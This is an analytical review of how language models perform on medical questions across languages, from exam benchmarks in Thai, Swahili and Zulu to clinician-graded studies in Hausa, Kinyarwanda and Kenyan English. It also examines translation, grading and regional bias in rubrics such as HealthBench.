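The best models of mid-2026 answer medical exam questions nearly as well in Swahili as in English, and somewhat worse in Zulu. Open models' scores drop far more, and a few fall below chance in Zulu. Most of this evidence comes from *HealMed* (August 2026), in which two bilingual medical experts reviewed every translated item. However, exam scores measure only part of what a patient or nurse needs from an assistant.

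### How HealMed works

The benchmark has the same 1,000 items in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Of these, 300 are multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical exams. Another 300 ask whether a passage, such as part of a patient's history, supports or contradicts a statement. The remaining 400 are open-ended questions, half of them sent by members of the public to the US National Library of Medicine.

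The Thai translations came from GPT-5.5. The others came from GlobMed, a larger dataset that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built with Claude models and describe in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*. For each item, one expert rated the translation and corrected it where necessary, and a second rated it independently and checked the corrections. The 23 experts were fluent in the languages they reviewed. They work in the Americas, Asia and Britain, and none lists a workplace in Africa.

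### From English to Zulu

Fourteen models answered the multiple-choice and passage items. Average accuracy was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The drop in Thai was close to the drops in Japanese (6.1) and Chinese (6.5), which both have far more labelled data than Thai.

The table averages each model's accuracy, as a percentage, over the six datasets that these items came from.

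| Model | Released | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proprietary** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Dec 2025 | 88.7 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 88.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 78.6 |
| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 82.3 | 77.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Jun 2026 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 72.6 |
| **Open, general** | | | | | |
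| Gemma 3 27B | Mar 2025 | 70.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 77.4 | 73.7 | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 78.6 | 71.3 | 63.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | Apr 2025 | 81.8 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Sep 2024 | 77.0 | 70.4 | 45.3 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | Apr 2025 | 67.4 | 60.7 | 37.0 | 17.4 |
| **Open, medical** | | | | | |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | Dec 2024 | 80.7 | 77.9 | 56.9 | 43.9 |
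| MedGemma 27B | May 2025 | 76.9 | 68.2 | 60.7 | 41.0 |
| MediPhi 3.8B | Feb 2025 | 65.7 | 40.3 | 30.0 | 26.6 |

In Zulu, the five proprietary models lost about 9 points on average and the nine open ones lost about 40, so the overall average loss of 28.9 points is not typical of either group.

*HealMed* itself reports smaller gaps, of 1.9 to 5.5 points for the proprietary models and 13.6 to 20.8 for the medical ones, because it compares the average of six higher-resource languages with the average of Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Good results in Thai partly offset the losses in Zulu, and the higher-resource average includes Japanese and Chinese, which are harder for the models than English. From English to Zulu, the proprietary models lost between 5.7 points (GPT-5.4) and 13.2 points (Claude Sonnet 5). If about 15% of a model's results changed between the two languages, each of these gaps would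 have a margin of error of about three points.

Most of the open models are older than most of the proprietary ones, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. But age can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's o4-mini and Qwen3 32B both came out in April 2025, and in Zulu o4-mini lost 10 points while Qwen3 with reasoning lost 51.

The spread between models also widens in harder languages. The scores of the middle half of the models spanned 8.5 points in English, 24.9 in Swahili and 44.4 in Zulu. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 with reasoning were less than three points apart in English and 48 points apart in Zulu.

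Some of the lowest scores probably reflect answers in the wrong format as well as poor medical knowledge. Without reasoning, Qwen3 correctly answered one of 75 Zulu questions from a Spanish medical exam, while random guessing would get at least 15 right on average. The prompt asked for a single letter, and the model most likely often failed to give one that the scoring program could use. MediPhi, the only model in the table small enough to run on very modest hardware, scored about as well as random guessing in Zulu.

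### Open-ended answers

Ten of the models also answered the open-ended questions. GPT-5.5 graded each answer from 1 to 5 on completeness, agreement with a reference answer, agreement with medical consensus, appropriateness and safety. The average grade was lower than in English by 0.36 points in Thai, 0.94 in Swahili and 1.26 in Zulu. The share of answers with an average grade below 3 was 10.3% in English, 22.8% in Thai, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu.

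Language problems were more common than unsafe advice. GPT-5.5 flagged wrong or misleading medical terms in 64.2% of the Zulu answers, serious fluency problems in 52.7%, and the wrong language or confusing language mixing in 30.9%. It gave 22.5% of the answers a safety grade of 2 or lower. Eight of the ten models tested were open models from 2024 and 2025, so these rates mostly reflect how those models performed.

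GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash got slightly higher grades for their open-ended answers in Zulu than in English, even though both models' exam scores fell in Zulu. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.2 in Zulu and 4.1 in English, and Gemini averaged 4.0 in Zulu and 3.7 in English. GPT-5.5, which graded the answers, may have been too lenient with fluent Zulu. It clearly detects garbled Zulu, but nobody has checked whether it detects a wrong drug name in a well-written Zulu answer. The researchers compared its grades with those of medical experts only in Thai, Chinese and Japanese, using 45 answers in each language. They were within one point of each other for 96% of the Thai answers, 89% of the Chinese ones and 64% of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.5 may also give higher grades to text from a related model. Gemini beat GPT-5.4 on the exam items in all four languages in the table but got lower grades for its open-ended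 answers.

Refusals played almost no part in the results of these two models, which hardly ever declined a question in any language.

### What the experts' corrections changed

The researchers kept the uncorrected machine translations and gave the models both versions. For each model and dataset, they calculated how much the corrections changed the score:

adjusted shift = (score on corrected items − score on machine-translated items) − the same difference in English

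The English items needed no translation, so the second part removes differences between the two runs that the corrections did not cause. The average size of the shift, ignoring its direction, was 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, larger than in any of the higher-resource languages. Corrections raised some scores and lowered others, so the average score can stay the same even when individual scores shift by several points.

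Chance probably accounts for a good part of these shifts. Each model answered each item once, with some randomness, and the multiple-choice datasets have only 75 items each. If 10% of a model's results flipped when it answered the same items again, its score on 75 items would typically move by about three points. Subtracting the English difference removes any general change between runs, but it adds the random variation in the English scores.

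The Zulu shift is especially hard to attribute to the corrections, because the experts changed only 1.1% of the words. They could have edited lightly because the translations were good or because they were lenient. In Swahili they changed 1.8% of the words, although they rated those translations the lowest of any language.

The Thai shift is more convincing. Models were about as accurate in Thai as in Japanese, so chance should have affected both languages about equally, but the shift was larger in Thai. The experts also changed 9.1% of the Thai words. Some of those changes may not have fixed errors, because Thai doctors use many English technical terms and can find a translation harder to understand when it puts every term into Thai.

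An uncorrected benchmark can therefore overstate or understate a model's score by several points on a small set of questions. Translation errors of that size could explain why one frontier model appears three points better than another, or much of the small gap that the best models show on the unedited translations in Global MMLU, but not the 51 points that Qwen2.5 lost in Zulu.

Uncorrected translations may be much worse in other African languages. Yang and colleagues had experts rate samples of the team's translations in six languages. On a five-point scale, accuracy averaged 4.93 in French, 4.41 in Swahili and 3.74 in Yoruba. The two Yoruba experts agreed only 53% of the time on whether a translation's accuracy was poor, middling or good. A low Yoruba score on this benchmark is therefore weaker evidence against a model than a low Swahili score.

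Scores can also rise for reasons other than better understanding. On one GlobMed dataset with two possible answers, Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.4% in English, 69.3% in Wolof and 29.4% in Zulu. The model probably kept choosing the same answer in Wolof, and that answer was usually correct. It is very unlikely that the model understands biomedical abstracts better in Wolof than in English.

### Does medical training help?

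Developers can prepare a general model for clinical use by training it further on medical text and exam questions. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from the GlobMed benchmark, on which Yang and colleagues tested 56 models from 2025 or earlier. It has 9,670 test items in 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, and each model answered every item five times. The table shows average percentage accuracy across all 12 languages.

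| Starting model | After further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 37.7 | 42.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | GlobMed-MedGemma 4B | 42.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | GlobMed-Qwen3 4B | 43.8 | 62.2 |

The first two rows show the effect of Google's medical training. Other medical models did not always get better exam scores than their general counterparts. Most of the HuatuoGPT models gained less than four points, and one scored lower. Several other medical models also scored lower, some by more than 20 points.

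*HealMed* and GlobMed report conflicting results for MedGemma 27B in Zulu. On GlobMed, Yang and colleagues found that it beat Gemma 3 27B in all 12 languages. In *HealMed*, it scored six points higher than Gemma in English but nine points lower in Zulu. Two thirds of the Zulu deficit comes from a single dataset of 75 questions, on which MedGemma did worse than guessing, so another problem with answer formats seems likely. GlobMed is the better evidence on this point because it has far more items and repeated runs.

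Training on medical questions in all 12 languages produced much larger gains (last two rows of the table). After this training, a model with four billion parameters scored higher than Gemma 3 27B, which is nearly seven times its size. This matters for clinics that need a model they can run locally.

These gains probably overstate how much medicine the models learned in Zulu or Yoruba. Many of the training questions came from the same collections as the test questions, and the same translation process produced both, so the models may also have learned the exams' format and the translator's wording. Yang and colleagues didn't test the trained models on open-ended questions. They also can't release the models, because some of the training data came from patient records with restricted use.

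Some general models without special training did better than any of these. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, which can run on a well-equipped personal computer, averaged 67.4%, and the larger gpt-oss-120B averaged 74.7%, less than three points below the best proprietary model. The *HealMed* comparison included neither, so it makes the gap between open and proprietary models look wider than it is. Reasoning before answering also helped most models, though it made answers slower. It added 4.7 to 6.1 points for three sizes of Qwen3.

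### Is it still better to ask in English?

In 2023, *Better to Ask in English* compared chatbots' answers to health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and found the answers less often correct and less consistent outside English. At the time, people who could write English well were better off asking in it. With the strongest models, choosing English over Swahili now makes little difference on exam questions. GPT-5.4 scored 1.6 points lower in Swahili than in English, and none of the five proprietary models dropped much more than five points. English still has some advantage over Zulu, but exams don't measure the risk that patients describing symptoms in a second language may leave out or misstate something important.

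Developers can also write a model's instructions in English while leaving the question in its own language. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2024 and 2025 the same 114 Swiss practice exam questions in German, French and Italian versions prepared by professional medical translators. Accuracy ranged from 64% for Llama 3.3 70B to 87% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The odds of a right answer were about a third lower in Italian than in German, although both are well-resourced languages. English instructions raised the odds of a right answer by about 80% overall, but the two best models, Claude and GPT-4o, did about equally well either way. The study didn't test low-resource languages, but English instructions are easy to try with them.

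Some models switch to English without being told to. *HealMed* examined 15 of HuatuoGPT's answers to Thai questions. Seven included visible reasoning, and in all seven it was mainly in English. For Chinese questions, the model reasoned in Chinese in all 15 answers.

Giving a model reference material can help too. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested this in Basque and Kazakh. The best method was to search for evidence in both English and the language of the question, which brought accuracy close to that of high-resource languages. PubMed, the main index of medical research, was of limited use because it covers few languages.

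### What an exam score leaves out

The Zulu version of HealMed mostly tests American and Spanish medicine. Its questions come from sources such as US and Spanish exams, notes from an American hospital and letters to an American library. The experts corrected the language but did not replace the drugs or guidelines with South African ones.

For *AfriMed-QA*, Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) did the reverse, keeping the language English and changing the place. They collected 15,275 questions from 621 contributors in 16 countries, many of them doctors and medical trainees, and tested 30 models from 2024 and earlier. GPT-4o did best on the exam questions with 79%, 8.9 points below its score on US licensing questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.6 points lower than on the US questions. The African questions may have been harder, so these differences don't measure the effect of place alone.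 Olatunji and colleagues give reasons to expect such an effect: available drugs and equipment vary, some communities vaccinate at different ages, and cancer patients often see a doctor much later.

Questions about local diseases may be easier for language models than other medical questions. In *Beyond English Benchmarks*, Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026) turned 2,892 published Brazilian case reports into a test in Portuguese and English, and four models did better on diseases endemic to Brazil than on the rest. *AfriMed-QA* had a similarly surprising result, with models doing better on questions that mentioned African places than on those that didn't.

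The Brazilian cases also suggest that a language gap on one task doesn't predict the gap on another. Models named the right diagnosis 7.5 to 12.1 points more often in English, but English gave no clear advantage in listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests or planning treatment. The result for choosing tests means little, since every model scored below 0.10 out of 1 in both languages, which left little room for a gap.

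Correct answers can depend on the local health system and on the date. One of the Swiss questions describes parents who phone a doctor's practice at 5 pm because their two-year-old has just had a first seizure and seems feverish. Claude answered that the child should go to an emergency centre. The keyed answer is to see the child at the practice the same day, which works only where such appointments exist. Another question asks which extra vaccine a four-year-old with eczema needs. Its keyed answer is based on a vaccination schedule that Switzerland has since changed, and none of the options is right under the new one. A Hausa translation of such questions would have the same problems.

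Exam questions also supply all the facts needed to answer them, whereas a parent may ask how much malaria medicine to give without mentioning the child's weight. A good assistant would ask for it. HealMed can't measure whether a model does, because each item allows only one reply and the prompt for open-ended questions tells the model to output only the answer. Yang and colleagues came slightly closer to realistic conversations by translating 30 examples from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, into five languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. They report that differences between languages persisted. But a model judge graded the English answers and medical experts graded the others, so some of the difference between English and the other languages could come from the graders.

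Finally, an average score weights all mistakes equally. A HealMed question about which tissue a motor nerve connects to counts as much as one about a life-threatening condition. Sending a healthy child to hospital lowers the score as much as keeping a child with meningitis at home. If 30 of the 300 multiple-choice questions described emergencies, a model that missed three of them would get one emergency in ten wrong but lose only one percentage point.

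## Clinical advice judged against local guidelines and by local clinicians

In a July 2026 study, small models that can run offline gave fairly good advice about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English, but poor and sometimes dangerous advice in Hausa. In a Rwandan study, local doctors rated larger models' answers highly in English and almost as highly in Kinyarwanda. Both studies judged free-form advice by local standards, which is closer to clinical use than an exam is. But the first used only 12 questions, and the second used different questions for each language.

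### What refusal rates miss

When a parent asks in Hausa how to treat a feverish child, the main danger is a fluent but wrong answer, because the parent may well act on it. Refusal rates don't measure this danger, since a model that answers every medical question has a refusal rate of zero even if half its answers are wrong.

A high refusal rate can also just reflect a model's poor grasp of Hausa. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model that refused all 500 harmful Hausa prompts, but a model judge rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality. The tested model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts and often failed to engage with the Hausa text.

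*OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (Inuwa-Dutse, 2025) gives an example of the more dangerous failure. Inuwa-Dutse asked gpt-oss-20b in Hausa how *fiya-fiya* and *shinkafar bera* benefit human health. The model treated both as safe to eat, but the first is an insecticide and the second is a rat poison made of aluminium phosphide. In a survey of 61 people, 98% said the products were toxic, and the rest didn't know them.

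The published replies suggest that the errors came from gaps in the model's vocabulary. It identified *fiya-fiya* as moringa leaves and *shinkafar bera* as a locust, and began listing what 100 grams of the locust contains. Inuwa-Dutse instead proposes that polite phrases such as "thank you" weaken the model's safeguards and lead it to favour fluency over truth. But the paper doesn't compare the same questions with and without such phrases, or in English, so this explanation is speculative. It also doesn't give the number of questions tried, so we can't tell how common such errors are. A refusal test would probably miss them, because a model has no reason to refuse a question about the benefits of a food.

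### How the Hausa study worked

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, measured whether answers were right instead of whether models refused. They call their main measure correctness drift, the change in clinical accuracy between matched questions that differ only in language:

correctness drift = average correctness in Hausa − average correctness in English

They wrote 12 questions in English, four on each disease, each in a different form. A fluent speaker wrote the Hausa versions.

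| Form | What a good answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recall | Gives the standard treatment | How to treat the disease |
| Emergency | Sends the patient for urgent care | A child with malaria who is unable to drink |
| Leading question | Resists a harmful suggestion | A tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months and asks whether to stop treatment |
| Traditional remedy | Recommends effective treatment without dismissing the person | Whether a local preparation is enough |

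The standard was Nigerian national guidance. For malaria, it requires a test before treatment, recommends artemisinin-based drug combinations, and prohibits chloroquine for the most dangerous form of the disease. Tuberculosis treatment lasts six months, and stopping early encourages drug resistance. Each question came with a point the answer had to make and a list of statements it could not make. An answer that recommended chloroquine for malaria therefore counted as harmful, whatever the rater thought of the drug. The paper's reference list still has placeholders in place of the guideline editions, which makes the standard harder to check.

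Five of the six models could be run locally and had four to nine billion parameters. MedGemma 4B and BioMistral have extra medical training, while Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are general models. All five date from 2024 or 2025, and the researchers ran them in compressed form. The sixth was a frontier model they used through Google's Gemini service.

Two fluent Hausa speakers, neither of them a clinician, scored all 128 answers without seeing each other's scores. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a vague or partial one, 0 for a wrong, missing or unintelligible one, and −1 for an actively harmful one. They also recorded whether each answer expressed suitable caution, which language it was in, and how good the language was.

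### What happened in Hausa

The local models' average correctness score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, a correctness drift of −1.60. The frontier model's score fell from 2.00 to 1.75. Gemma 2 had the highest Hausa score of the local models, 0.67, down from 1.83 in English. Qwen2.5 also scored 1.83 in English but fell to −0.33 in Hausa. The two medical models did no better in Hausa than general models of similar size, and often did worse.

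The local models' near-zero average score in Hausa doesn't support Gabriel and colleagues' description of them as harmful on average. A model would average zero if all twelve of its answers were unintelligible, or if four were correct and eight were harmful, and these two models would be dangerous in very different ways.

Some models failed to produce any usable Hausa. MedGemma timed out on most of the Hausa prompts, perhaps partly because of how the researchers ran it. The raters could not identify the language of BioMistral's answers. Llama answered a substantial minority of the prompts in Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. A Hausa speaker would probably notice all these failures. Qwen and Llama gave the most harmful answers.

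To count the errors that people are likely to act on, Gabriel and colleagues define the Dangerous Confidence Rate:

Dangerous Confidence Rate = answers that are unhedged, confident and clinically wrong / all answers

The Dangerous Confidence Rate is a useful idea, but the paper reports no value for it in the text. The raters also had no separate label for confidence, so anyone calculating the rate would have to infer confidence from their labels for caution and language quality. The rate would also need to appear alongside a correctness score, because a model that writes only gibberish has a rate of zero, while one that answers half of all questions correctly and the other half confidently but wrongly has a rate of 50%.

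### How often the answers were harmful

Under the original labels, the local models' answers were harmful in 38% of Hausa cases, compared with 5% of English cases. Under a different definition of harm, the Hausa rate was 25%. The raters agreed on harm for 82.8% of the answers, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22.

The two raters disagreed on 22 answers. In nearly all of them, the first rater saw harm and the second did not, usually because a model had responded to an emergency with garbled or evasive Hausa. The first rater was judging what might happen as a result of the answer, while the second was judging its content. For example, a nonsensical answer about a child who can't drink contains no bad advice, but it doesn't tell the parent that the child needs urgent care.

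Gabriel and colleagues settled these cases with a rule. Failing to give the required urgent advice in an emergency counts as harm, even if the answer is unintelligible, but an unintelligible answer to any other question does not. Applying this rule produced the 25% figure. The rule is reasonable, but they wrote it after seeing the disagreements, so the new labels don't show that two people would apply it the same way.

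The two raters' rates were probably even further apart than the two published rates. If the original labels are the first rater's, that rater flagged 23 of the 60 Hausa answers from local models and three of the 60 English ones. With 22 disagreements and a kappa of 0.22, the second rater can have flagged only about four answers in total, which would put that rater's Hausa rate at 7% or less. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often these models cause harm.

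The evidence that the local models gave poor answers is much stronger. Kappa for correctness was 0.70, and in Hausa the second rater gave the local models an average of 0.18 and the frontier model 2.00.

### Eight answers from the frontier model

Of the 128 answers, 120 came from five local models, which each answered 12 questions in two languages. The frontier model gave the other eight, out of a possible 24. The paper reports that several calls to the frontier model failed with service errors, but doesn't say how many.

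The published averages confirm this count and show which questions the model answered. Because every score is a whole number, an average of 1.75 in Hausa requires four answers, or a multiple of four. Eight would leave none for English, so there must have been four in each language. The Hausa averages for the three diseases then work out as follows:

- malaria: 3 points / 20 answers = 0.15
- sickle cell disease: −6 points / 20 answers = −0.30
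- tuberculosis: 8 points / 24 answers = 0.33

The five local models would produce exactly twenty answers per disease, so all four extra answers were about tuberculosis. The totals also match, since the frontier model's 7 points and the local models' −2 add up to 5. The English averages can be reconstructed in the same way, so the models can be compared on the same questions.

| Models and disease | English | Hausa | Drift |
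|---|---|---|---|
| Local models, malaria | 1.25 | 0.15 | −1.10 |
| Local models, sickle cell disease | 1.85 | −0.30 | −2.15 |
| Local models, tuberculosis | 1.60 | 0.05 | −1.55 |
| Frontier model, tuberculosis | 2.00 | 1.75 | −0.25 |

The frontier model's success in Hausa therefore consists of three correct answers and one partially correct one, all about tuberculosis. Nobody scored its advice about the child with malaria who couldn't drink, or about a sickle cell patient with chest pain, fever and trouble breathing. None of its answers were harmful, but four answers in Hausa are too few to rule out a harm rate as high as 53%.

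The local models' results are more reliable, because the drop appears in all five models and all three diseases. One of the sickle cell questions was faulty because it used *agbo*, a Yoruba word for a herbal preparation, which seemed to confuse some models. But even if all five models scored −1 on that question, their average on the other three would be only −0.07.

### Is it the model or the language?

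The local models did fairly well in English, so switching to Hausa made their answers worse. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from the "deployable tier" and not from Hausa, because a frontier model can answer in Hausa, but their results don't support such a clean division.

The failure comes mainly from combining a weak model with a language it handles poorly. On the tuberculosis questions, using a local model instead of the frontier one lowers the score by 0.40 points in English. Switching the frontier model from English to Hausa lowers it by 0.25. Making both changes lowers it by 1.95, three times the sum of the separate drops.

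The tiers also differ in several ways at once, including model size, age, compression and the amount of Hausa in the training data. The researchers didn't test any model both with and without compression, so we can't tell whether compression lowered performance. A larger model doesn't guarantee usable answers either. In the Rwandan study, Meditron-70B, a medical model with 70 billion parameters, ran on data-centre hardware, but its answers in Kinyarwanda were unusable.

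The broader pattern is probably real, since *HealMed* found much larger losses in Zulu for open models than for proprietary ones. Gabriel and colleagues sensibly advise testing the kind of model that a clinic will use, in the language it will use. They also state that a frontier model met the standard for clinical guidance in Hausa, but four answers about one disease are far too few to establish that.

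### Questions from Rwandan community health workers

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from 101 community health workers, whereas the Hausa study used invented ones. These workers provide basic care in Rwandan villages and have little formal clinical training. They recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda, based on cases they typically see. Local nurses kept 5,609 of them, of which 1,133 concerned malaria.

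Five models from 2025 or earlier answered the questions, as did 14 Rwandan general practitioners and six senior nurses. Six experienced Rwandan doctors then graded the answers to a random sample of 524 questions. They gave grades from 1 to 5 on 11 aspects, including possible harm, missing information and understanding of the local context. Two doctors graded each answer, and the researchers dropped 18 questions on which the two doctors couldn't resolve their disagreements.

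In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron-70B 3.99. Gemini scored 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners on average. The doctors who graded the answers seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured ones, and they marked the clinicians down most clearly for leaving out important information.

The four models other than Meditron scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, and still beat the clinicians. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure correctness drift, because the doctors graded 416 questions in English and 108 different ones in Kinyarwanda, and one set may have been easier. The gap could also be partly due to chance. If a model's average grade varies between questions with a standard deviation of about 0.6, the difference between its two scores has a margin of error of about 0.13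 points. The paper is also inconsistent about DeepSeek, which it includes in the Kinyarwanda results but describes in the cost analysis as unable to work in Kinyarwanda.

The models have already answered each question in both languages, so a paired comparison would only require grading the English answers to the 105 questions that remained in the Kinyarwanda set. At the $9.17 that doctors earned per assessment, having two of them grade four models' answers would cost at most about $7,700.

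As with exam scores, an average rating can hide serious mistakes. A drop of 0.15 points could mean that every answer is slightly worse, or that one answer in 20 falls from a 5 to a 2.

The test was also easier than real use in some ways. The nurses removed questions that lacked the information needed for a sound answer, and linguists corrected the transcripts of the recordings. In a clinic, the assistant would get incomplete questions and might have to work from uncorrected transcripts, where a wrong word could change the meaning.

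### A Kenyan study in English

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study in Kenya, but entirely in English. In it, 145 nurses wrote 7,606 vignettes, or short case descriptions, and the researchers graded answers to a sample of 507.

| | Rwanda | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | Community health workers | Nurses |
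| Questions sampled | 524 | 507 |
| Language of the graded answers | English for 416, Kinyarwanda for 108 | English |
| Human answers from | General practitioners and senior nurses | 51 medical graduates |
| Graders | Six Rwandan doctors | Six Kenyan family physicians |
| Models | Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Meditron-70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, o3, DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma |

All five models scored higher than the Kenyan clinicians for following medical guidelines, averaging between 4.25 and 4.72 out of 5, compared with the clinicians' 2.86. The model o3 scored 4.86 for taking account of regional, cultural and resource-specific factors, and the clinicians scored 4.33. MedGemma, which can run on modest hardware, had an estimated chance of at least 90% of scoring 4 or higher in every category.

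The comparison with clinicians is less impressive than it looks from these figures. More than half of the clinicians had under a year of experience, and they wrote about 100 words per answer, while the models' typical answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. The clinicians wrote as if advising a trained nurse, who would not need every step spelled out. The models were instructed to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines. Mwaniki and colleagues caution against treating the results as evidence that models could replace clinicians.

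Agreement between the graders was also weak. Kappa for the models' answers ranged from −0.10 to 0.40, depending on the model and category. It was low partly because most grades were near the top of the scale. The grades are reliable enough to show that Kenyan physicians generally approved of the models' advice, but not to rank the models.

Good written advice doesn't necessarily improve care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) gave health workers at two Nigerian clinics feedback from a language model on their draft care plans. Physicians at the clinics saw the same patients and compared the plans without knowing which ones the workers had written with the model's help. On average, the feedback did not significantly improve agreement between the workers' diagnoses and the physicians'. The workers were only slightly more likely to follow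 recommendations that agreed with the physicians' decisions than recommendations that didn't.

### HealthBench and whose medicine it tests

Few countries have the staff to run studies like these for every new model. It takes fewer staff to have clinicians write the grading criteria once and let a model judge apply them. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known test of this kind. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The 262 physicians who wrote the criteria came from 60 countries and 26 specialties, as *Medmarks* (2026) notes, though most of the conversations are synthetic.

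Each conversation has its own list of criteria, or rubric. A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for errors and unsafe advice:

score = points for all criteria met / maximum possible positive points

Suppose a rubric gives 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 5 for warning against driving, and subtracts 8 for recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that does the first two but also recommends the drug scores (9 + 6 − 8) / 20, or 35%.

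Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that such rubrics can turn physicians' personal opinions and regional habits into a global standard. They also point to sparse coverage of neglected tropical diseases. They propose linking each criterion to a clinical guideline and its date, and giving more weight to criteria with stronger evidence, but they ran no evaluation, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out.

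Some evidence suggests that the criteria are more than opinion. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating medical AI, examined HealthBench Professional, a related test based on clinicians' conversations with a chatbot. With the help of a language model, the paper traced 881 of the 985 clinical criteria (89%) to a supporting passage in a guideline. Another 28 contradicted the guideline. The criteria could still be regionally biased, because an American guideline can support a criterion that is wrong in Kenya.

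*Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, S and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of that bias. Myna Bolo, a chatbot that gives women in Mumbai information about sexual and reproductive health, got consistently low scores when it answered 244 HealthBench questions in English. When asked which fish are safe during pregnancy, it recommended low-mercury fish common in India, such as rohu and katla, but the rubric required a list of fish sold mainly in the United States. When asked what a contraceptive coil costs, it gave Indian prices, while the rubric required American insurance rules and prices in dollars.

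Some of the low marks were fair. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she felt depressed, cried every day and couldn't sleep. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and advised seeing a doctor. Dey and colleagues object that the rubric required the answer to name antidepressants, but a grader in India might also find this answer too weak. Some questions also gave no location. A general assistant asked such a question about the law on breastfeeding in public should probably explain that laws vary, though a chatbot for Mumbai needn't. The study doesn't report how many low scores came from regional bias, and two of its own authors reviewed the answers.

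### Measuring the regional effect

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *JHealthBench-L* by making two Japanese versions of 79 HealthBench conversations. One version was a machine translation. For the other, a language model drafted changes to suit Japanese drugs, guidelines and services, and physicians reviewed them. Eighteen models answered both versions. Plenty of text exists in Japanese, so weak language ability is less likely to confound the results than it would be in Hausa.

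The average score rose only from 42.4% to 45.1%, and the models stayed in nearly the same order. About 14 of the 153 pairs of models swapped order. A translated test therefore seems adequate for a rough ranking.

It was much less reliable for judging particular pieces of advice. In 44 conversations, the user's messages were the same in both versions, so the same answers could be graded against both rubrics. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria with modified wording and on 7.3% of the unmodified ones, where only inconsistent grading could explain a change. Among criteria with changes specific to Japan, the verdict changed on 25.5%.

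One of these conversations, originally from Brazil, was about acute chest pain. The translated rubric awarded 9 points for giving Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of the 54 answers met that criterion. When the criterion was instead 119, the Japanese ambulance number, 48 of the same answers met it. An evaluator with only the translated test would have concluded that every model failed to give the right emergency number.

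More than a third of the problems the reviewers fixed were faults in the original HealthBench, unrelated to Japan. One criterion deducted 8 points for good first-aid advice, and another rubric both rewarded and penalised stopping the same medicine. Anyone adapting HealthBench for Nigeria would need clinicians to check for such faults as well as for foreign assumptions.

### Separating language from local medical context

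A model can give bad advice to a Hausa speaker because it processes Hausa poorly or because it lacks information about how Nigerian clinics treat the speaker's disease. To tell these causes apart, a test has to change one while keeping the other fixed.

| Study | Languages | Medical context | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HealMed* | English and eight others | Mostly American and Spanish | Language |
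| Gabriel and colleagues | English and Hausa | Nigerian | Language |
| Rutunda and colleagues | English and Kinyarwanda | Rwandan | Language, but also the questions |
| Mwaniki and colleagues | English | Kenyan | Neither |
| Hisada and colleagues | Japanese | Original and Japanese | Medical context |

For the small models in the Hausa study, language was clearly a bigger obstacle than local guidelines. They had to meet Nigerian guidelines in both languages, and still averaged 1.57 out of 2 in English. The Kenyan results are consistent with this, since Kenyan physicians rated MedGemma's English advice highly, while MedGemma 4B mostly timed out in Hausa. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies asked different questions and may have used different sizes of the model.

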